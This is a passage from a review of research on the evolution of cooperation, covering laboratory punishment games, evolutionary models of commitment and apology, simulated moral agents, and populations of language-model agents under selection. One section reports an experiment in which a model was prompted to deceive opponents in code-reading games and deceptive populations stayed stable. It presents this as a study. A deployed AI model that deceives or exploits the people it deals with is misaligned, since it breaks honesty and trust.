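In laboratory public goods games, many people contribute substantially at first, but contributions fall towards zero within a few rounds. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups play six rounds without fines and six with them, and reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice. Players paid to fine others even though they could not benefit if those people later contributed more, and contributions rose. But average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because the fines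 used up more than the extra contributions produced.

In other experiments relevant to the voluntary model, people who could choose between a game with fines and one without came to prefer the one with fines, though most needed a few rounds to overcome their reluctance. Hauert and colleagues suggest that anyone who freely accepts the risk of a fine is unlikely to be a defector, which makes groups with fines safer for contributors.

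People also punish contributors. Rand and Nowak report that this is generally rare in Western countries, except as revenge in repeated games. Experiments across a wider range of societies have found a substantial amount that explicit retaliation cannot explain. In Rand and Nowak's own online experiments, people who chose a loner's payment when it was available contributed less in a later compulsory game and punished high contributors more. This fits their model, in which loners do most of the antisocial punishing, but they note that habits evolved in optional games are only one possible explanation.

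The evidence on "anything else" is mixed. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a version of the game in which contributing harmed both the contributor and the group. Players contributed more when they could punish one another, which left them poorer. But according to *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, people in social dilemmas punish defection itself, even where it is common. People apparently bring ideas about what deserves punishment into the laboratory, whereas the farmers' custom could have required anything. Those ideas may usually favour cooperation, but the first experiment shows that they can also lead people to enforce harmful contributions.

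Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, tested two predictions of the theory that competition between groups shaped punishment. As predicted, people punished defectors in their group more when it was competing with another, and competition did not affect how much they punished cooperators. These results support the theory's account of when people punish, but the behaviour could have evolved in other ways.

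In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) observed a custom of punishing defection develop. Groups of ten students played ten anonymous rounds. They could send written messages and punish defection, and punishment was more effective when more students joined in. Each group then passed its experience to the next "generation", either through written advice that the experimenters read aloud or through members who stayed on. Over the generations, the groups became better at coordinating punishment. Unlike the punishers in most of the simulations, who had to act alone, the students could communicate and learn from their predecessors.

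That difference also matters outside the laboratory. Researchers dispute whether individuals in small societies sustain cooperation by punishing others at a loss to themselves. Historical communities often relied on institutions that coordinated punishment and made it less burdensome, which reduces the advantage of leaving it to others.

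## Simulated agents with commitments, apologies and virtues

A punisher acts after the offence and gives up some of its own payoff to do so. Two players could instead agree beforehand on the penalty for a breach. The computer scientists The Anh Han and Luís Moniz Pereira have built evolutionary models in which players can make such agreements, and in some of them also predict each other's intentions, apologise, forgive, take revenge or feel guilt. Their *Evolutionary Machine Ethics* treats these emotions as strategies, so an agent counts as feeling guilt if it follows a certain rule, whatever it is made of.

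### Agreements before the game

In the simplest version, two players meet once, and cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. Before they play, one player proposes that both commit to cooperating and pays ε to arrange the agreement. If the other refuses, they don't play. If the other accepts and then defects, it owes compensation δ.

The cheat ends up with b − δ, so cheating brings a loss when δ is larger than b. The betrayed proposer ends up with δ − c − ε. If δ equals b + ε, the proposer gets b − c, the same as from mutual cooperation with no arrangement cost. Han and Pereira found that raising the compensation δ beyond about b + ε brought no further improvement, and they conclude that contracts don't need extreme penalties.

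Agreements allow another kind of free riding, in which players accept proposed agreements but leave others to pay for arranging them. Han and Pereira report that a central institution can solve this by arranging agreements for everyone. Agreements also reduce the threat of antisocial punishment, because only a player who breaks one owes compensation.

A player who can predict another player's intentions may not need a commitment from them. In Han and Pereira's simulations, players who inferred intentions did better than those using Tit for Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, even after a deduction from their payoffs for using this ability. Players needed commitments when their predictions were unreliable.

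### What an apology has to cost

In repeated games, an honest player will sometimes defect by mistake. *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) gives players a way to repair the damage. An apologiser proposes a commitment before the first round and then cooperates. Whenever one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector must pay the other an amount γ before the next round. If it doesn't, the relationship ends and the defector owes a larger compensation, δ.

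In the main example, b = 2, c = 1, γ = 2, δ = 2.5 and ε = 1. Games last ten rounds on average, and 5% of moves go wrong. The population has 100 players, who tend to copy those with higher scores. New strategies appear so rarely that nearly everyone plays the same one at any time. The table gives the percentage of time the population spent with each strategy, first with commitments and then in a version where players could apologise but not make commitments.

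| Strategy | With commitments | Without commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Apologiser**: cooperates and pays for its mistakes | 75 | 23 |
| **Fake apologiser**: accepts the agreement, defects and never pays | 6 | 48 |
| **Pure defector**: refuses every agreement and defects | 10 | 18 |
| **Fake committer**: accepts, defects and pays every time | 5 | 8 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 4 | 0 |
| **Unapologetic cooperator**: cooperates but never pays for mistakes | – | 2 |

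A small apology does not deter fake committers. If no one makes mistakes, a fake committer earns b − γ per round from an apologiser, while an honest partner would earn b − c, so cheating is more profitable whenever γ is less than c. With γ = 0.5, the fake committer earns 1.5 points per round, compared with 1 for an honest partner, and its victim loses 0.5. With γ = 2, the fake committer earns nothing and its victim gains a point per round.

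The full condition also allows for mistakes and for the cost of arranging the agreement. An apologiser is more likely to replace a fake committer than the reverse if

γ > c + 3ε(1 − w)/[4(1 − 2α)],

where w is the probability of another round and α is the error rate. With the numbers above, the apology has to cost more than about 1.08. Han and colleagues call an apology "sincere" if it costs enough, so the word says nothing about remorse. The most successful apology was much more expensive with commitments than without them.

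They also added Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift to the population. The apologiser was the most common strategy at every error rate they plot, up to 20%. When they removed it, defectors took over.

Apology without commitments does poorly partly because the model averages payoffs per round. By that measure, a fake apologiser does better against an apologiser than two apologisers do with each other. But the victim breaks off contact after the first unpaid offence, so over a whole game the fake apologiser would earn about 2 points from its one successful defection, while ten rounds of cooperation would earn about 10. Averaging makes sense if a fake apologiser can immediately find another victim. If new partners are scarce, apology without commitments should do better than 23%.

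A later model by Han, Pereira and others let players choose between revenge and forgiveness after a broken agreement. Without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game once a partner broke one. Forgiveness after an apology produced even more cooperation if apologizing reduced the offender's payoff enough. If the reduction was too small, fake committers dominated, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone.

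Han and Pereira describe a similar result for guilt. A guilty agent counts its own offences, and when the count reaches a threshold it punishes itself and changes its behaviour. Agents that did this regardless of their partner lost out to agents without guilt. Cooperation could thrive if agents atoned only when a defecting partner also atoned.

In all these models, the researchers supplied the moral content by choosing which strategies were available. They decided that players could apologise, what an apology was and who would accept one. The rules also collect the compensation automatically, which leaves unexplained how anyone would enforce it. Selection, which works through imitation in these models, determines only how common each strategy becomes. No player learns from its own experience during a game.

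### Virtues as adjustable dispositions

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke wanted artificial agents to develop character through experience, as Aristotle thought people do. In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) explained that few programmers had tried this because courage and fairness depend on context and on an understanding of other minds, which makes them harder to code than rules or utility functions. He thought it was feasible if designers treated a virtue as a disposition to act in certain ways and stopped trying to reproduce the full human depth of virtue ethics.

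Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, put such agents into a simulated world called BridgeWorld. They live on a central island and cross bridges every day to look for food, which grows on only one of four surrounding islands at a time. They can starve, or fall off a bridge and drown. Three kinds of request test three virtues:

| Request | Virtue | Too little | Too much | Effect of helping on the helper |
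|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is the food?" | Honesty | Deceitfulness | Truthfulness | None |
| "Help, I'm in the water" | Courage | Cowardice | Recklessness | May drown too |
| "Can you spare some food?" | Generosity | Selfishness | Selflessness | Loses food |

Each virtue is a number from −1 (deficiency) to +1 (excess). A threshold rule uses this number and the situation to select one of two actions. The numbers also affect whether an agent asks for help. For example, an agent that doesn't know where the food is will ask only if its generosity is below 0.5. Neither extreme is good for the group. If nobody helps, some agents die when others could have saved them at little risk, and if everyone always helps, some drown in hopeless rescues or give away food they need.

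The agents learn from a reward that Stenseke calls eudaimonic, after the Greek word for flourishing. The designer chooses a goal for each agent, such as receiving praise and avoiding blame. After each action, the agent classifies the outcome and checks whether it is now closer to that goal or further from it. If it is closer, the virtue behind the action gets positive reinforcement, and the agent becomes more likely to do the same in a similar situation. An agent can also learn from a "moral exemplar", another agent with the same goal that has achieved more of it.

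This learning takes place within an agent's lifetime. Don Howard and Ioan Muntean had proposed evolving populations of neural networks until virtuous ones appeared, but Stenseke objected that the search would be impractically large and that they had not clearly defined fitness. The difficulty of defining fitness had also led Wallach to ask how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral".

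Stenseke reports that the agents learned to tackle the cooperation problems while showing moral character, dispositional virtues, learning from experience and the pursuit of eudaimonia. The result on cooperation is more informative than the rest, which largely describes how he built the agents. He named the virtues, wrote the dilemmas and supplied the reward. The agents then learned the settings that earned the most reward, so the moral value of what they learned depends heavily on what the reward measures. Agents that seek praise will learn whatever their neighbours praise, including harmful customs like the grain burning in the earlier example.

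### Scoring morality separately from fitness

Researchers can also let behaviour evolve first and judge it afterwards. In the Evolving Ethics project, Steven Mascaro, Kevin Korb, Ann Nicholson and Owen Woodberry let selection determine which behaviours spread, then used a utilitarian measure separate from fitness to judge whether that was good.

A strategy's fitness and utilitarian scores can differ. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, defection spreads because it has higher fitness, but it lowers the utilitarian score because it leaves everyone worse off.

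The moral content comes from the second score, which somebody still has to choose. Suppose one behaviour leads to a population of 1,000 with one unit of welfare each, and another to a population of 400 with two units each. The first is better if the measure is total welfare (1,000 against 800), and the second is better if the measure is average welfare.

### Digital terraria

Nathaniel Kremer-Herman's group at Seattle University builds a utilitarian calculation into the agents instead. It uses Sugarscape, an artificial society that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced in 1996. Its agents move around a grid gathering the sugar and spice they need to survive. They can also trade, lend, reproduce, catch diseases, and kill members of other tribes for their goods. By default, each agent makes the move that brings it the most resources.

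Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, replaced this default with a version of Jeremy Bentham's method for adding up the pleasures and pains an action causes. An agent scores each possible move as

s × (its own gain) + (1 − s) × (the total gain of the others affected),

where s is its selfishness. An egoist has s = 1, a utilitarian s = 0.5 and an altruist s = 0.

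Suppose one move would gain an agent 6 units but make its neighbours lose 7, while another would gain it 3 and affect nobody else. The egoist scores them 6 and 3 and takes the first. The utilitarian scores them −0.5 and 1.5 and takes the second. The altruist scores them −7 and 0, but it would also score starving at 0 if that affected nobody else. This helps to explain why the altruist societies did badly, and why slight selfishness was enough to rescue them.

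Utilitarian societies had more than three times the population of the others, and their members lived longer. However, these societies also had slightly higher death rates and less wealth per agent. A doomed agent's loss counts in the utilitarian calculation, but its neighbours' combined gains can outweigh it. Kremer-Herman and colleagues acknowledge this as a central criticism of Bentham's theory.

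Kremer-Herman and Jiang (2025), in *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, let selfishness change during an agent's life. After each turn, an agent checks how long it could survive on its current stores. If that time has fallen, its selfishness, s, goes up by 0.01, and otherwise it goes down by 0.01. They ran each version from 200 starting positions for 5,000 turns, which covered at least fifty generations.

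| Initial selfishness | Societies extinct, s fixed | Societies extinct, s adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** (0) | 83 | 61 |
| **Utilitarian** (0.5) | 0 | 13 |
| **Egoist** (1) | 89 | 26 |

Adjustment helped both extremes but harmed the utilitarians, whose selfishness fell sharply during the violent early period. Societies that began as egoist settled at an average selfishness of about 0.52, and those that began as altruist at about 0.25, so the starting point still mattered. The rule is a very limited form of learning because it responds to shortage but does not account for whether being more selfish made the shortage better or worse.

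The group has also tested whether a basic income could replace moral reasoning. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski (2025), in *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, gave greedy agents one unit of sugar and one of spice per turn. They then increased the maximum loot from a killing and the number of tribes, which gives agents more potential victims. The table shows how many of 200 societies died out.

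| Tribes | Maximum loot | Greedy | Greedy with basic income | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

The basic income worked almost as well as utilitarian reasoning when conflict was mild, but one extra unit of loot ruined most of the societies that relied on it. However, everyone in the utilitarian societies followed the same rule, so there were no egoists to exploit them. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski consider it impractical to enforce ethical behaviour on agents from many different designers.

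The 2024 experiments included mixed societies. When at least 40% of the initial agents were utilitarians and the rest egoists, more than half of the societies ended with a larger population than they started with. At 60%, about three quarters did. These figures measure total population, so they don't show whether the utilitarians' share of it rose or fell.

In all these experiments, the designers wrote the moral content into the decision rule. Agents reproduce and die, but when everyone in a society has the same fixed selfishness, selection cannot favour one degree of selfishness over another. Kremer-Herman and Jiang propose starting future societies with every degree of selfishness from 0 to 1, which would give selection differences to act on.

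## Populations of language-model agents under selection

Kremer-Herman's agents had only the moral rule that their designers gave them. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including moral advice and many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma and Tit for Tat. When researchers put such models into an evolving population, they usually copy and vary a piece of text, such as a prompt or a strategy in plain English. The model then interprets that text to choose each move.

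Cooperation can enter the population in ways that it couldn't in Axelrod's experiments. His strings began as random letters, and mutation flipped letters regardless of their effect. A language model may cooperate in the first generation, before any selection. When asked to vary a strategy, it may also tend to make the strategy more generous, more cautious or just longer.

Suppose the agents in one generation give away 50% of their money on average, and the half that survives gives away 52%. Newcomers read the survivors' strategies, write their own versions and give away 58%. The next generation then averages 55%. Selection contributed 2 points of the 5-point increase and rewriting contributed 3, but a graph of average generosity would show only the total.

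### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran the first well-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs. In each pair, the donor gives up any amount and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between roles and never meet the same partner twice, so only indirect reciprocity can reward giving. A donor sees what the recipient last gave, what the recipient's partner in that round had given earlier, and what that partner's own partner had given before that.

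After twelve rounds, the richest six agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and join the survivors in the next generation. There are ten generations in all. If nobody gave anything, everyone would end a game with 10 units. If everyone always gave everything, half the players would hold 30 units after the first round, and that wealth would double each time it changed hands. By the end, half the players would hold 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units and the others would have nothing, an average of 30,720.

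Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot start below some threshold of initial generosity, similar to the barrier for Tit for Tat among defectors, but five runs are too few to locate it.

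They also tried a version in which donors could pay some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Claude's populations became richer on average and Gemini's became poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, and Claude agents in 0.06%.

It is less clear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In six generations of its best run, survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also frequently more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out such a bias in how new agents rewrite survivors' strategies. Their prompt also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection, unlike Axelrod's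 strings.

### Strategies written in advance

Researchers can avoid the rewriting problem by having a model write all its strategies before selection begins. Willis and colleagues did this in 2025 with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and Zúñiga Bolívar repeated their experiment in May 2026 with four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then converted them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs.

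The evolving population had twelve agents. Each had one of the three attitudes and, for every match, drew a strategy at random from the set for that attitude. Agents with higher scores were more likely to reproduce, and each run ended when all twelve had the same attitude. With four agents of each attitude at the start and no selection, each attitude would take over in a third of the runs.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) tested models from four Chinese laboratories in the same way. One outside model, GPT-5.4 Mini, converted all their strategies into programs so that differences in coding ability would not distort the comparison. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs with the standard prompt that ended with only aggressive agents. With noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

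| Model | Equal mix | Equal mix, noise | Eight of twelve aggressive | Eight of twelve aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
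| **GLM-5.1** | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |
| *No selection* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without noise, aggression did much worse than chance with every model, for the same reason that Tit for Tat can outscore Always Defect in long games. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned just over 1 point per round against every kind of strategy, while its cooperative strategies earned roughly 3 against all but the aggressive ones. The experiment required equal numbers of each kind of strategy, so these scores aren't evidence that the model prefers to cooperate.

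The result does depend on how well the models write each kind of strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies at first averaged 61% of the cooperative strategies' score. After Claude criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones averaged 91%. Aggressive agents then won 23% of the runs that started from an equal mix, up from 2%, and 59% of the runs that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12%.

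Zúñiga Bolívar also tested four models with three styles of prompt and counted in how many of the twelve combinations cooperation was the most common outcome. The count was ten in the first study and six for the Chinese models. The difference means little, because neutral strategies cooperate almost as much as cooperative ones, so which of the two wins is often nearly random. When another model converted a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, the count rose from six to nine.

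The differences in aggressive outcomes changed less in that check, by no more than four percentage points. Without noise, DeepSeek and GLM ended in aggression significantly more often than Qwen and Kimi. The four Chinese models and the four Western ones both averaged 5%. However, all 500 runs in each condition reuse the same 75 strategies, so they precisely measure the effect of chance in selection, but not how much another 75 strategies from the same model would differ.

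These matches were also very long. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once.

### Models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let language models inspect the other player's code, as Danielson's robots had done. They gave the model Kimi-K2 three sets of instructions. One agent was told to maximise its payoff, another to do so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and a third to use deception where it helped. In each of ten stages, two opposing agents each wrote a program that could read the other's program and then play ten rounds against it. Each agent saw its opponent's latest program and the results before writing its next program.

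The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the agents relied more on what they had learned from earlier stages. The programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, where they settled on variants of Tit for Tat, but more complicated in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

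Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting mixture determined the outcome. Selection acted on three fixed instructions through a table of measured payoffs. The agents did not pass programs to a next generation, and the cooperative agents' restraint came from their prompt.

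### Larger groups

With more than two players, the outcome depends heavily on group size and on whom the agents imitate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) let agents copy others with higher payoffs in three group dilemmas, including a public goods game. In groups of 64, selfish agents took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved more cooperation in two of the three games.

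In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) show how population size alone can change which model is favoured by selection. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. As in the public goods game, a player who contributes less than the others comes out ahead of them.

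When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. With several groups, members of successful groups can outscore free riders in failed ones.

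Four of the five models contributed about as much when the risk was zero and contributing helped nobody as they did when there was a risk, so their contributions were often not a response to the danger. When Huynh and colleagues stated in the prompt that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk dropped from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, but both still contributed the fair share at a 10% risk.

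### Moral types among hunter-gatherers

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, used language models to study how human morality might have evolved. Their agents live in a simulated band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. They lose health over time and restore it by gathering plants or hunting, which is safer in company. They can also share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. The model GPT-5-mini controls each agent, and its prompt assigns one of four moral types:

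- **Universal** agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them.
- **Reciprocal** agents help those who return the same concern.
- **Kin-focused** agents help only their relatives.
- **Selfish** agents help nobody. They try to have many offspring but don't look after them.

Every run began with two agents of each type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had at least one living member after 80 steps. Several types could survive the same run.

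| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Less opportunity to talk** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Moral types hidden** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality had the most stable outcomes and that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness in every setting. The baseline doesn't support this very well, because selfish and reciprocal agents each survived in two of eight runs, and kin-focused agents did best. With scarce food, reciprocal agents survived in three of four runs and selfish agents in one. If both types had an even and independent chance of surviving each run, a gap at least that large would occur about 29% of the time. When types were hidden, universal agents survived in four runs and selfish agents in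 none, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The agents' reasoning produced behaviour that a payoff table would miss. When food was scarce, selfish agents recognised one another as rivals and attacked each other first. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost useful partners. Universal agents did not have to make this judgement.

But no new moral disposition evolved in these runs. Offspring inherited their parent's type unchanged, so selection could only preserve or eliminate the four types that the researchers had written. How the types were defined also affected the outcome. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent, which selfish parents by definition don't provide, so selfish agents are at a disadvantage partly because they neglect their children.

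### A control without selection

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let prompts mutate but also measured the effect of mutation alone, a control the donor-game study lacked. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, did arithmetic with five-digit numbers and did not interact with each other. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

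Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other did not penalize errors but charged 1 unit for each token (a small piece of text) that an agent produced. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor Claude had any information about the payment rule.

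In the neutral version, no agent earned or paid anything. The program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Each version ran ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for errors** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
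| **Charge per token** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The selection pressure came from the payment rules. An agent breaks even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. The typical starting agent missed both thresholds and lost more than 200 units a round in either market. Prompts in the first market came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while one in the second read "You are a silent calculator". Selection for short answers in the second market removed the written working that Claude needs to get such sums right, even though the market did not reward wrong answers.

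The neutral control, which had no selection, matters most for interpreting other studies. Accuracy still rose by 29 points, apparently because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is too large to ignore. Without the control, readers would attribute the whole 57-point rise in the first market to selection, although the selected agents finished only 27 points above the neutral ones. The control may overstate the rewriting bias in that market, because it replaced two agents per round while the market replaced an average of 0.74. In the token market, selection had to overcome any such bias, so the evidence for selection is stronger there.

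Vallinder and Hughes could run a similar control for the donor game by choosing the six survivors at random and leaving everything else unchanged. If Claude's agents still became more generous, the rise would reflect how Claude rewrites advice. If they didn't, selection would be the better explanation.

### Sensitivity to wording

Results can depend on how researchers write the prompt, which a neutral control cannot detect. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which they described each player as strategic and intent on maximising its payoff, and changed only the layout of that description. Two GPT-5.2 players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a plain paragraph. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku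 4.5, but it was 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Moral language in the instructions also raised cooperation, while changing the format of the game's history made little difference. When prompts evolve, a rewrite that changes only the layout can therefore act as a very large mutation for one model and as no mutation for another.

Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger checks. A study that explores what might happen should at least show that its result doesn't depend on one prompt, model or random seed. A claim about why something happens requires varying the agents' descriptions, their memory and the rules of interaction, and advice on policy requires the most testing. By this standard, Vallinder and Hughes's conclusion that language models do not all evolve human-like cooperation is fairly well supported, because failures by some models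 are enough to establish it.

Zhou and colleagues make a stronger claim, that cooperation and mutual help drove survival in conditions like those of early humans. They repeated the baseline with two other models, and kin-focused agents again did best. They also reworded the prompts in two ways, but for these versions they report whether agents still behaved according to their assigned type, not whether the same types survived.

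## Whether cooperation learned in one game carries over to other settings

Changing the layout of a prompt was enough to change how often some language models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and a different game changes far more than the layout. Most of the strategies described so far, from Axelrod's strings to the prompts in the donor game, were each tested in the same game they were selected in, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

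### What a fixed game supplies

The iterated prisoner's dilemma settles much that players in other settings would have to work out. Players have only two moves, and the researcher has labelled one of them "cooperate". The payoffs never change, so selection can fit a strategy to them. Players know who their partner is and what that partner did last. They can't walk away, seize the other player's points or propose a third option.

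Which moves count as cooperation depends on the game's payoffs. If the temptation payoff T in the repeated prisoner's dilemma rises from 5 to 8, two players who always choose the move labelled C still earn 3 points each per round, but two who take turns exploiting each other now average 4. Two Tit for Tat players would never start taking turns, because both open with C. If one of them opened with a defection instead, they would alternate and both do better, although an observer who counted C's would record less cooperation.

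The word "cooperation" is even vaguer outside a payoff table. If several people's programs share a computing budget, cooperating might mean using less of it, letting the most urgent job go first, or cancelling somebody else's pointless job to free capacity. These actions can conflict, and none is labelled as the cooperative one.

A strategy can fail in a new setting for three reasons. It may be undefined there, as "copy the other player's last move" is when the two players have different options. It may be defined but score poorly, as conditional cooperation does in Chicken. Or it may have been fitted to its old opponents, like the strategies that Axelrod's algorithm bred to exploit one member of a fixed panel of eight. Changing the partners but not the game isolates the third problem. Changing the game tests for the first two, but a low score alone is not enough to tell which of them occurred.

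### Several games at once

In 2007 Jenna Bednar and Scott Page published a model in which agents with limited cognitive capacity play several games side by side. An agent without the capacity for a separate rule for every game has to reuse one. The agents came to behave consistently across games, but their behaviour differed between populations. They were slow to change and sometimes did worse in a given game than they could have. Bednar and Page regarded these patterns as marks of culture.

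The two versions of the dilemma above show why reuse can make sense. Suppose an agent plays both equally often, always with partners who share its habits.

| Habit | Points per round, T = 5 | Points per round, T = 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always take turns** | 2.5 | 4 | 3.25 |
| **A separate rule for each game** | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

If using a second rule lowers the agent's score by more than 0.25 points per round, its best strategy is to take turns in every game. An observer who saw only the standard game would think the agent had learned badly. This kind of carry-over is therefore easy to get, but the agent is carrying over a habit that may suit the new game poorly.

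### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Another way to get cooperation in several games is to train an agent on a moral aim and hope that the aim transfers. Tennant and colleagues call this a hybrid method, because a person writes the moral principle into the reward and the agent learns by trial and error how to act on it. A utilitarian reward, for example, is the sum of both players' payoffs. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, this sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating is then the better move whatever the other player does, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma. A reward based on duty instead subtracts points for defecting against someone who has just cooperated.

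In 2024 the same three researchers used such rewards to train a language model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, then tested it on other two-player matrix games. Some of the moral strategies carried over. The training could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the new games were too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to show that the model had learned something general. It also criticises the experiment for training on the model's choices without considering the reasoning behind them.

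The game with T = 8 would better test whether a model has learned the utilitarian aim or only to pick the move called "cooperate". In this game, the utilitarian reward is 6 if both players cooperate and 8 if exactly one does. A model that had learned the aim would look for a way to take turns, while one that had learned the move would keep cooperating and earn a lower utilitarian reward. The two models behave identically in games where mutual cooperation gives the highest total.

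An agent whose moral aim transfers perfectly to a new setting may still score poorly there. A utilitarian agent facing Always Defect receives a moral reward of 5 every round, but its opponent scores all 5 points. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports from earlier work that ethical constraints can encourage language models to cooperate in games but may also make them easier for self-interested agents to exploit. An agent that can be exploited this way needs protection from selection or a way to tell what kind of opponent it faces.

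### A cooperator for games without labels

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that works out whom it is dealing with. They wanted one that needed no new strategy for each game. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" chooses whatever action gives it the highest value of

its own payoff + the sum, over the other players, of (its belief that the player is like itself) × (that player's payoff).

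"Like itself" means the other player chooses by the same formula. The belief starts at 50% and changes with what the other player does.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both Bayesian Reciprocators, and each in turn can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Bob starts with a belief of 0.5 that Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator, so he values her gain at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. That is more than the 1 point he would lose, so he intends to give. He would stop if his belief fell below one third.

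Suppose Bob also thinks Alice might be selfish or unconditionally altruistic (25% each), and every player makes the wrong move 2% of the time. Alice moves first and keeps her money, which only a selfish player would do on purpose. By Bayes' rule, Bob's belief that she is selfish rises to 94%, and his belief that she is like him drops to 4%. He now values her gain at about 0.12 and keeps his money too.

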